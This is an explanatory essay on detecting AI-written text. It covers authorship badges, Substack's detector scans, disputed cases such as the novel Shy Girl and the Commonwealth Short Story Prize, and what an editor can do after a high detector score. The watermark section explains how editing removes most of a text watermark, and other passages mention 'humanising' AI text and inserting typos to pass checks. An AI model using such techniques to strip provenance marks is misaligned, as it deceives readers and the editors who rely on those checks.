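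It would also need money. Rasenberger says that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no money set aside for lawsuits. A new non-member pays $10, about $2 of which goes to identity verification. A $100,000 lawsuit would use up the remaining $8 from 12,500 such registrations, more than twice the number of titles registered by March 2026, when members paid nothing. Cease-and-desist letters cost less and may end most disputes.

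The Guild could test books as well as collecting signatures. Rasenberger says it may do so once it finds software that won't label human writing as AI. This caution is understandable, since the Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* notes that publishers have already cancelled several books over suspected AI text. But more recent evidence about the best detectors is more encouraging about false flags. At a rate of one false flag in 10,000 books, testing the 5,000 registered titles would produce an average of 0.5 false flags. The rate for whole books may be higher, but the Guild could respond to a flag by asking for the author's drafts instead of refusing the mark. The larger weakness is that a detector would still pass some AI text.

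Signatures and scores could support each other, because a signature discourages some AI users from applying and a detector catches some of those who apply anyway. If half of the AI users in the example above were unwilling to sign a false statement, AI users would fall from a half to a third of applicants. The probability that a text with a badge was human-written would then rise from 91% to 95%, or from 61% to 75% if applicants could make repeated attempts.

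In May 2026, Verify My Writing announced a partnership with AI-Free Cert, which records creators' declarations on a blockchain. The blockchain makes a declaration hard to alter later, but it doesn't verify that the declaration is true.

### Human words or a person who answers for them?

An employee could type an advertisement for a food supplement by hand without believing it or checking its claims. Any accurate detector would pass it, and the employee could truthfully attest to having written every word. A doctor might dictate her findings, have a model turn them into an article, correct each sentence and publish it under her name. She couldn't honestly get a badge, but someone looking for health advice should still prefer her article.

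Manual do Usuário's *I don’t really like the “Human-made” badging trend* quotes Substack's Chris Best conceding that "not all slop is made with AI". A badge for human wording accepts a careless advertisement if a person wrote it, but excludes a careful doctor's text if AI worded it.

By contrast, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, in effect since August 2026, requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as review. According to the European Commission's guidance, quoted in African Tech Roundup, somebody "must hold the ultimate legal responsibility" for publishing the text. The doctor's article probably wouldn't need a label, because she reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. A badge for responsible authorship could follow the same principle by naming the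 person who checked the work, so readers know whom to send corrections to.

Attestations already come closer to this than scores do. A Verify My Writing certificate describes a document, whereas a Human Authored registration identifies a person who has signed a declaration and can be sued over it. John Degen, who helped to launch the Canadian scheme and registered his own crime novel in Britain, says that his declaration is "not about proof. It's about a promise." He has years of drafts but doesn't want to join a contest to prove he is human. His promise means most to readers who already trust him, and they might have believed him without a logo. The verified identity and the legal risk give strangers some reason to believe him too, but the promise covers only how he wrote the book, not its quality.

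Some readers do care about the wording. Friedman's copyeditor, Nicole Klungle, reads a lot of fiction through Amazon's Kindle Unlimited and told Friedman she would "absolutely value" a sign that a book was entirely human. The actress Harriet Walter, endorsing a certification scheme called Books By People, said she needs to know whether another human heart is speaking to her. An AI novel that an editor had checked for errors would not satisfy either of them. "Human-written" is therefore a reasonable label for a novel or a memoir, where the writer's choice of words is much of what readers want, but a poor one for a news report or a guide to tax returns.

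### Do badges affect sales or trust?

Friedman wrote in March 2026 that no studies showed a higher market value for certified books and that publishers didn't seem eager to seek certification. When she asked Newton why writers pay for a certificate that no agent or retailer requires, he cited pride and the wish to stand out. She suspects that the demand comes from anger and professional insecurity, and that advertising one's humanity may look like weakness.

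The registration figures are no answer to her, because they measure what authors want. A few thousand authors thought a free or cheap logo was worth a few minutes. The testimonials on Winston AI's sales page, where a blogger says his readers appreciate the badge, aren't evidence about readers in general either.

An online bookseller could test whether the Human Authored logo increases sales by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a book's page and comparing how many in each half buy the book. Comparing sales of certified and uncertified books wouldn't settle the question, because authors who register may also be better at promoting their work, or may write in genres whose readers dislike AI. The bookseller could then ask buyers what they thought the logo meant. If many answered that somebody had tested the book for AI, those buyers would be trusting the logo because of a check that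 the Authors Guild doesn't make.

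## What do scans and badges do to writers?

No bookseller appears to have measured how a badge affects sales. But researchers have run many experiments on how readers' opinions change when they suspect or learn that AI wrote a text.

### The cost of being suspected

In the preregistered experiment reported by Chu, Men and colleagues (2024) in *Nationality, Race, and Ethnicity Biases in and Consequences of Detecting AI-Generated Self-Presentations*, Americans judged invented college applications and were more likely to suspect international students of using AI. Writing style affected their suspicions even more than nationality did. However, participants were more suspicious of Asian and Hispanic applicants when the application presented them as domestic students, so racial stereotypes probably played a part as well as assumptions about second-language English.

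Participants who suspected AI use thought less of the applicant and found the personal statement worse and less authentic. Because participants formed the suspicion themselves, some of this link may be due to readers being quicker to suspect AI when they dislike a statement.

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked people to judge press releases by fictional freelancers whose names and photographs signalled gender, race or nationality. There was some evidence that participants suspected men of using AI more than women, and freelancers with East Asian names more than those with white American ones. But once participants suspected a freelancer, they gave lower marks and were less willing to recommend hiring, whatever group the freelancer belonged to.

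Real admissions decisions show the same pattern. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays submitted to a public policy programme that did not scan applications, and compared applicants with similar records. Each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, or 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted more than two. Because GPTZero assigned the AI labels, the officers' dislike of an essay can't have caused them, though applicants who used AI may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. AI had also improved the essays, so the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay when the researchers compared essays of similar quality.

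So writers already face a penalty for looking like AI users before anybody runs a detector. Because the officers were only moderately good at spotting AI essays, some of the penalty probably fell on people who had written their own. An accurate scan could clear those people and make the penalty more certain for applicants who did use AI.

### What a label changes

Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the quality of the prose by giving everyone the same text and telling a random subset that AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 people. On average, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. Describing the work as a collaboration between a person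 and an AI didn't reliably reduce the drop.

Results varied more between experiments than the average suggests. In one experiment with 2,755 people (reported in the study's *Online Appendix*), the label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality. Where the label did lower ratings, the lower ratings were associated with a belief that the work had taken less effort and was less authentic.

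Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower income. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and told half of their 654 participants that ChatGPT had written it. The other half believed Brown had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, which puts the average rating in the AI group below about 61% of ratings in the other group.

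Abel and Johnson then interrupted the story and asked participants how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The two groups had spent about the same time reading, and their offers differed by a fifth of a cent. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. They rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower but offered no less for it. This is the best evidence that an AI label may make readers admire a writer less without reducing what they will pay. But someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, and paying a few cents for an ending is different from paying for a monthly subscription to a particular writer.

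Substack's scan gives a percentage instead of a simple label. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. Its 261 Japanese participants read a text, rated its author and were then told what percentage of it "was generated or edited by AI", with the supposed AI sentences highlighted. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the stated percentages were random, from 0 to 100.

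As the percentage of AI contribution rose, participants rated the author as less trustworthy, competent, caring and likable, and were less interested in further contact. AI use harmed trust and likability most in personal letters. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed 10%. But readers differed widely. The percentage, the kind of writing and the reader's knowledge of AI together explained only about a fifth of the variation in how much opinions changed. People who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

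Some participants in Nakano and colleagues' study were pleased by a result of 0% and thought the author more capable or sincere for having written without AI. A clean scan might also improve readers' opinion of a newsletter writer. But the study's participants had no reason to question the number, while the people most likely to request a scan already have doubts and may also doubt the result.

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes. None followed a real writer's readers for long enough to find out whether the bad impression lasts.

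### "Shy Girl"

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor forces her to live as his pet, in February 2025. Early reviews were good. Hachette released the book in Britain that autumn, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for spring 2026.

Readers had been complaining for months about the prose of the novel Hachette pulled, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor wrote that the novel read like a language model's work, and that a YouTube video calling it "AI slop" reached 1.2 million views. A detection company scored the manuscript at 78% machine-generated.

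In March 2026 The New York Times took evidence of AI use in the horror novel *Shy Girl* to its publisher, Hachette. A day later, according to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition, saying it had conducted a thorough review. It also withdrew the British edition, which had sold about 1,800 print copies. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, reports that Hachette had concluded AI generated large portions of the book.

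Ballard denies using AI herself. She says an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used it, Particle.news' *Hachette Cancels U.S. Release of 'Shy Girl' and Pulls U.K. Sales* reports. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*, she said, "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

Ballard's account and the detector's score can both be true. If the acquaintance put AI text into the manuscript, the detector correctly flagged text that Ballard hadn't generated. More scans couldn't establish who generated it, but drafts from before and after the edit might, as might the acquaintance's testimony.

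It is also unclear how much the score mattered to Hachette, which already had readers' complaints and then the newspaper's evidence. Hachette has not released the specific findings of its review, according to AInauten's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which passages it judged AI-generated, or whether it tested Ballard's explanation before dropping her.

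### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

On 12 May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Within days, people on social media accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of generating "The Serpent in the Grove" with AI. They pointed to its style and shared results from detectors.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Rausing added that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that perhaps nobody would ever know, as quoted in Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Claude's answer is weak evidence because Claude is a general chatbot and nobody had measured how often it wrongly flags human-written stories.

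Pangram's results deserve more weight. Unpublished's *The Real Scandal Isn't That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* reports that the journalist Vauhini Vara ran fifteen years of regional winners through it for The Atlantic. It flagged four stories as largely AI-written, one from 2025 and three from 2026, including Nazir's. With five winners a year, about 55 stories date from before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of those. By the rule of three, its false positive rate on such stories is probably below about 5.5%. Even at that rate, the chance of three or more false flags among a year's five winners is about 1 in 700.

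That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be, since a single panel chose all the 2026 winners and may have favoured one kind of prose. If Pangram had trained on the older winners, as one Reddit user suspected, its clean record on them is also weaker evidence of its accuracy. Pure bad luck is still an unlikely explanation for the flags, but the detector may have misjudged a style, or writers may have used AI to edit their own drafts.

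The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, decided not to use detectors because it considered their results inconsistent. It spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". On 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner.

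Nazir said the story grew out of memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad and went through six or seven drafts. He often dictated to his phone with speech-to-text software and refined each line before moving on, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). It is unclear whether the software only transcribed him or also tidied his sentences, as some dictation tools do.

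Pangram had also flagged the winning story for Canada and Europe, by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta. WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* reports his reply that the detector had also classified text "revised or introduced during the editorial process" as AI-generated. If an editor wrote that text without AI, the classification was a false positive. But Pangram judges words together with the surrounding text, so it could give an editor's few sentences the same label as the passage around them. Such an error would be little evidence about the rest of the story.

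The decision didn't end the dispute. Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean region in 2015, had been furious in the spring that the Foundation was standing behind Nazir, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). In October, Kejera attacked the evidence from the other side in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), objecting that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English and that the winners had not agreed to have their stories scanned. The charge of bias rests mainly on the 2023 tests of older tools, but nobody has tested current detectors on a large set of Caribbean fiction, so bias remains possible in this case.

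Nazir kept his prize, but Granta no longer publishes the winners. The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* reports that the Commonwealth Foundation has postponed the opening of the 2027 competition until January while it revises the rules. In November the Caine Prize for African Writing confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as its winner only after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026).

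In both the Ballard and Nazir cases, readers noticed the style, and a detector then gave them a number to cite. The institutions reached opposite decisions, and neither has released enough of its evidence for the public to check its decision.

### How Substack's writers reacted

Most evidence of writers' reactions to Substack's scans comes from individual posts and interviews, which show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. 404 Media reports that Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, told her viewers that one false accusation could leave a reputation "almost irreversibly tarnished". Sam Illingworth complained that scans begin from suspicion, when writers and readers need ways to build trust.

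Some writers, like deBoer, pay for a detector to defend themselves. A writer who gets a bad result may then try to change her style, but she has little information about what to change. She can delete the em dashes without knowing whether they affected the verdict. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes the same difficulty among writers who say that editors' detectors falsely flagged them. If many people rewrite prose they wrote themselves to pass a detector, readers will lose some of the individual style that scans are meant to protect. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

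Mack Collier, who writes the newsletter Backstage Pass, refuses to apologise for using AI. He wrote without it for 20 years and says that if he stopped using it, he would publish less and his posts would be less structured. Isley and colleagues' results make his claim about quality plausible, but they also suggest that some readers would judge him less favourably for using AI even if it improved his posts.

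404 Media found that many readers welcomed the scans because they were exhausted by undisclosed AI text. Their approval is consistent with Lemee's fear, since a tool can help most of its users and still ruin the occasional writer.

### When silence looks like an admission

Writers who don't want scans or badges may find them hard to avoid. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, even if no law requires it, because buyers assume the worst about sellers who keep quiet.

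Suppose five newsletter writers use AI for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their text. Readers prefer less AI, and each writer can prove the true figure at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 40%. The writers at 0% and 20% therefore benefit from disclosing their figures, and the average among those still silent is then 60%.

| AI share of writers still silent | What readers assume | Who gains by disclosing |
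|---|---|---|
| 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 40% | The writers at 0% and 20% |
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 60% | The writer at 40% |
| 60%, 80% | 70% | The writer at 60% |
| 80% | 80% | Nobody |

At the end, only the heaviest AI user is silent, and readers know it. Economists call this process unravelling.

Substack allows scanning unless the writer disables it, so a reader who sees the "AI detection unavailable" notice knows that the writer chose to turn it off. How likely the post is to be AI-written depends on which writers do this. Suppose that 20% of posts are largely AI-written and that their writers disable detection 60% of the time. If other writers disable it for only 5% of their posts, 75% of the posts with the notice are largely AI-written. If other writers disable it for 30% of their posts, because they distrust Pangram or object on principle, the figure falls to 33%.

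Human writers who opt out of detection therefore protect one another, as long as enough of them do it. Someone who disables it on every post also reveals less about any one post than someone who disables it only once. On Substack, disabling it every time takes more work, because writers have to opt out post by post.

The argument for unravelling fails if proof is expensive. An honest novelist who expects a certificate to bring in $5 won't pay $10 for it, so readers shouldn't hold its absence against her. The argument also fails if proof is unreliable. A human writer whose style tends to trigger the detector has good reason to avoid it, while a heavy AI user who has found a way to pass has good reason to invite scans.

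Readers also have to notice when a writer doesn't claim human authorship, and know that the writer could have claimed it. Most members of the Society of Authors have not joined its badge scheme, so British novels without the logo are still normal. Readers must also agree that AI writing is a drawback. Someone who subscribes for stock tips may not care who words them, and a writer whose readers don't care loses nothing by not making the claim.

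*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) provides some evidence on how readers treat a missing byline. The study gave 254 Americans a very short story by Claude with a human byline, an AI byline or none. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human byline, 4.52 with the AI byline and 4.37 with none. The story without a byline rated lowest, as the disclosure argument might suggest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

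The participants' guesses about effort differed much more clearly. They thought the story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it had a human byline, 75 minutes when it had none and 6 minutes when it had an AI byline. So they didn't treat a missing byline as an admission that AI wrote the story. However, they had no reason to expect a byline, whereas a Substack reader who sees the notice knows that the writer could have allowed a scan. About 14% of the original 300 participants also couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author, even though they were told immediately before the story.

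### Do honest writers gain?

Being able to prove that you wrote your own work can leave you worse off. Suppose readers would pay $10 for a newsletter they knew to be human-written and nothing for one they knew to be AI-written. If 20% of newsletters are AI-written and nobody can tell which, a newsletter is worth $8 to them. Now suppose writers can buy a perfectly reliable badge that costs $3 per subscription. A human writer who buys it keeps $7 instead of $8. But once other human writers have the badge, readers will assume that a newsletter without one is AI-written and pay nothing for it, so she has to buy it too.

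Suppose readers will pay $10 for a human-written newsletter, but only $5 when half of all newsletters are AI-written and there are no badges. A $3 badge that lets an honest writer charge the full $10 leaves her $2 better off. In this example, honest writers gain only if the badge costs less than $10 multiplied by the share of newsletters that are AI-written, so badges become more useful to them as AI text spreads. But if Abel and Johnson's participants are typical, readers may pay little or nothing extra for human writing, and even a cheap badge would lose writers money.

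Substack's scan is free for writers, so most human writers have little to lose from it if Pangram's error rate is as low as the best tests suggest. The exceptions are those who write like a model. They can either allow scans and risk readers seeing a false flag, or refuse scans and have readers see the notice.

Scanning would also help readers and honest writers if it led other people to stop passing off AI text as their own, but no published figures show whether it has done so on Substack. A ban without checks wasn't enough to deter many of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' study. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't used AI, but in 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written.

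The sharp drop in flagged responses in Reagle's course is the most encouraging example. But he also gave zeros for AI writing, a penalty that Substack doesn't impose, and his students may only have learned to disguise their use of AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, studied disguise by giving 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces, warning half that a detector would scan the result, and having 251 judges compare the texts. Such an experiment can show whether a warning changes how AI-assisted prose reads, but the behavior of 21 people writing on request is weak evidence of what newsletter writers will admit to their subscribers.

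Pangram's percentages for Substack aren't enough to answer the question either. They would fall if writers stopped using AI, but also if writers got better at hiding it. If writers kept using AI but started disclosing it in their "How I make this" statements, the percentages might not change, even though fewer readers were being deceived.

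## Can a writer show authorship without a classifier?

A detector's percentage can't show whether a writer hid her use of AI, disclosed it or never used any. She may have other evidence of authorship, and an editor who doubts her can look for more.

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost to the writer | How it can mislead | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of process | What the writer claims to have done | A few minutes | She can lie | Nobody, without other records |
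| Drafts and version histories | How the text developed | Privacy | She can retype AI text | Anyone she shows them to |
| Watermark | That a particular company's model chose some of the words | None | A translation of human writing carries one too | Organisations with access to that company's detector |
| Skilled readers | Whether the prose resembles a model's | None, unless she hires them | They judge style, as detectors do | Other skilled readers |
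| Editor's inquiry | Whether she knows the work and it fits her earlier writing | Time and stress | Nerves can look like guilt | The editor |

Drafts and an editor's inquiry can do the most to clear an innocent writer. A watermark can expose a careless AI user, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Skilled readers' judgments can support or weaken a writer's claim to authorship, and a statement alone isn't enough to clear a writer.

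### Statements of process

*Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026) offered the "How I make this" statement as a way to "set expectations for readers". One writer quoted by Substack talks for 10 to 15 minutes, has software transcribe the recording and then drafts with a model. He tells readers that if a scan reports AI assistance, "that's accurate and expected". Another statement reads, "This involved a lot of hard, human work. Not AI." Readers can't verify either statement, but the first describes transcripts that an editor could ask to see.

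Hybrid Horizons argues that a useful statement about how a text was written must be "specific enough to fail". "Written with AI assistance" rules out almost nothing. If a writer says she checked every study she cites, a reader can look one up. If she says the model proposed the structure but not the conclusion, an editor can compare that with her drafts. The newsletter would attach a statement to every post, so that readers could check whether the statements are consistent across the archive. It concedes that a writer can invent a description of her process as easily as a paragraph.

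An admission of AI use is more believable than a denial. Readers tend to think less of writers who disclose AI use, so few people would falsely admit to it. A denial is weak evidence because a liar loses nothing by making one, but it is all that a writer who didn't use AI can offer.

### Drafts and recorded sessions

Google Docs keeps a version history, with dated copies that show how a document changed. Other programs record every keystroke so that someone can replay the session. A person usually writes an essay unevenly, perhaps trying three openings, moving a paragraph and cutting a joke a week later. If a model wrote the essay, the history may show 2,000 words pasted in at once.

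But a writer may paste in her own text after drafting it in another program or dictating it to a phone, as Jamir Nazir did. Someone can also retype a chatbot's essay, and the recording will show a person entering every word. Copying tends to run straight from the first sentence to the last, with few changes except corrected typing errors, but a patient cheat can add false starts and have a model write "earlier drafts".

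After an accusation, a writer can invent drafts, but she can't easily backdate a version history on Google's servers. Records from before anyone raised a doubt are therefore much better evidence than files she produces afterwards. They are less convincing if she knew from the start that somebody would ask for them. If a prize required a version history from every entrant, it would catch AI users who didn't know about the requirement, but it would give the others a reason to retype generated text to create a history.

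The records also contain everything the writer decided not to publish. A journalist's first draft may name a confidential source, and a memoirist's may describe a relative's illness. Keystroke recordings show when the writer worked and how long she hesitated. She can limit the exposure by sharing her screen with an editor she trusts and showing the history of two or three disputed paragraphs, but she can't do that for thousands of subscribers.

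### Watermarks in the words

A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides which one the model uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers can't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the text contains more words that match the key than chance would explain.

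In a simplified watermark, the key marks half of the possible next words as favoured, and a different half each time. A human writer picks a favoured word 50% of the time. Suppose a watermarked model does so 60% of the time. In 200 words, the person averages 100 favoured words and the model 120. The person has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 120 by luck. In 50 words, the model averages 30, and the person has about a 10% chance of reaching that, so short texts can't give a confident result.

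One large advantage of this method over a classifier is that the choices set by the key have nothing to do with style. A person who writes plain, predictable English should be no more likely to match them than a novelist with an odd vocabulary.

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists the current models and several older ones as watermarked worldwide. On some of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a programmer changes the settings that control word choice.

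OpenAI followed on 5 October with a plan to add watermarks to ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's test results support this description. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

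We would expect such a steep drop if the watermark depends on preceding words, because changing one word also spoils the check on the next few. If each check uses a word and the four before it, changing a quarter of all words at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the checks intact. OpenAI's method may work differently, but moderate editing can remove most of a watermark of this kind.

A detected watermark is also ambiguous because, according to Anthropic, it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a Portuguese novelist has Claude translate her own story, the English version carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the company's warning that proofreading may trigger a detection. Anthropic later added that a handful of corrections may be too few to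 register.

If an editor finds no watermark, the text may still come from another company's model, from ChatGPT outside the EU or from an open model run without watermarking. Few people can check for a watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including media outlets, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. A magazine might get access to Anthropic's detector, but an accused freelancer probably couldn't.

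### What EU law requires

The companies are adding these watermarks because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

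The law requires marking whether or not a company signs the voluntary code of practice. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, and the European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. The marking has to be reliable only "as far as technically feasible", so the law doesn't guarantee editors a dependable test.

The EU AI Act doesn't require publishers to tell readers about every marked text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Claude's watermark can flag writing that the model only proofread, a use the Act exempts. A fully AI-written article can also appear without a label under the Act's exception for human review.

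### Readers who know the signs

Jenna Russell, who led the study of American newspapers, also tested how well people recognise AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 150 human-written nonfiction articles, each under 1,000 words, from eight American publications. They had language models write a counterpart to each one from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the 300 articles in five rounds of 60 and explained every decision. In two rounds, the AI articles had also been paraphrased or "humanised" to make them harder to recognise.

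Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing, and who took part only in the first round, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than guessing, although they felt confident. Five readers who often used such models caught 93% of the AI articles in that round and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones. Over all five rounds, these five experts, judging by majority vote, missed one AI article and flagged no human ones. By the rule of three, a panel with that record could still wrongly flag up to 2% of human articles.

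Single experts were much less reliable. One wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles overall, and 30% in the round with Claude's writing. Another caught none of the humanised articles. An editor who asks one skilled colleague can therefore expect more mistakes than from a panel. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so five opinions on an article cost $10.

Readers can also explain their judgments, which a classifier can't. The experts mentioned overused words such as "crucial", vague optimistic endings and a habit of replacing "says" with "notes" or "explains". A writer can respond by showing the same habit in her older work. But readers and detectors both judge style, so a person who naturally writes like a model may fail both tests. And if readers treat grammatical errors as a sign of human writing, a cheat can add some. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers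 put typos into their work on purpose.

The models in this test date from 2024, and readers' skill may not carry over to newer ones. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' more recent data were only moderately good at spotting AI essays, though they weren't chosen for their experience with language models. Chris Callison-Burch, quoted in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, doubts that studies show people are good at detecting AI "in all conditions".

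### Looking at the writer's other work

Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator told the Reuters Institute that running several detectors can help an editor who suspects a reporter of using AI, but only as one part of an investigation. The editor can also compare the article with the reporter's older work, talk to the reporter about the writing process and ask for a document history. The institute warns that even then, the editor usually can't be certain.

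A writer's older work is most useful as evidence if it predates ChatGPT. If a columnist already wrote short, balanced sentences and tidy conclusions in 2019, the same features in 2026 are poor evidence of AI. A sudden change is more suspicious, but a new editor, an illness or a different kind of assignment can also cause one. First-time writers have no older work to compare, and a 20-year-old has little adult writing from before ChatGPT.

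A conversation can test whether the writer knows her material. She should be able to say why she began with a particular scene, where a figure came from and what she left out. A reporter can also show interview notes and recordings, which prove that she did the reporting but not that she wrote the article, since she could have given them to a model. Someone who studied an AI draft carefully could answer most questions about it, and an anxious writer might answer badly about work she wrote entirely herself.

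### An editor receives a high AI score

Suppose a freelancer sends a magazine a 2,000-word essay about caring for her father. The magazine's published rules allow AI for research and proofreading but not for drafting. The editor's detector labels the essay 92% AI.

The editor should first rule out the problems he can check without asking the writer for anything. He confirms that he scanned the whole essay, without long quotations or stray text from the web page, and records the detector's version. Then he reads and scans several of her earlier pieces, preferably including some from before ChatGPT. If the detector also flags an essay she published in 2018, her style is probably the cause, and he can drop the matter.

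If the older work doesn't resolve his doubt, he should write to her privately, tell her the score and ask how she made the piece. He should ask specifically about translation, dictation, grammar software and help from other people. She may reply that she wrote in Polish and had Claude translate the essay. The score would then be no surprise, and he would have to decide whether to allow translation, since his rules don't mention it.

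Suppose she says instead that she wrote it herself in English over three weeks. He should ask what records she has, and offer to look at the history of a few passages on a call so that she can keep the rest private. Missing records should count against her much less than good records count in her favour. Suppose 60% of honest writers could show a convincing history, and 5% of AI users could fake one. If the score and everything else he knew had put the chance of AI drafting at 60%, a convincing history would lower it to 11%, while having none would raise it only to 78%. If he had started at 97%, the same history would lower it only to 73%, and he would need more evidence before he could feel sure that she wrote it.

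On the same call, he should ask her about the essay's content, such as which scene was hardest to write and what she cut. If he is still unsure, he can give the essay to several experienced readers, mixed with other submissions and without the score. If the magazine has access to a watermark detector, he can use that too, but he should wait until she has described her process, because a positive result means little unless he knows whether she used Claude for something the rules allow.

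Rejecting the essay for breaking the rules would be justified if the writer admitted that a model drafted it, if a chatbot's reply was left in the text, or if records contradicted her account. For example, the document's history might show that the finished essay was pasted in all at once an hour before she submitted it. She should have a chance to explain that first, since her real drafts may be in another program. Invented quotations justify rejection whether a person or a model produced them. A high detector score alone is not enough to find that she broke the rules, even if she has no drafts.

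The editor may still be left with a high detector score, a sharp break from the writer's earlier style and vague answers about her own father. A magazine doesn't have to publish every submission, so he can reasonably decline the essay without claiming to know who wrote it. Alan Finkel's certification company ProudlyHuman tells unsuccessful applicants that it "could not confirm that it was human-written", and the editor could use similar wording. He should not send the score to other magazines or post it online, because damaging her career would require much stronger evidence than declining one essay.

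If the inquiry clears her, he should publish the essay and give her a short, dated note of what he checked. If a reader later runs the essay through a detector and gets the same 92%, she can show them the note from someone who has seen the drafts.
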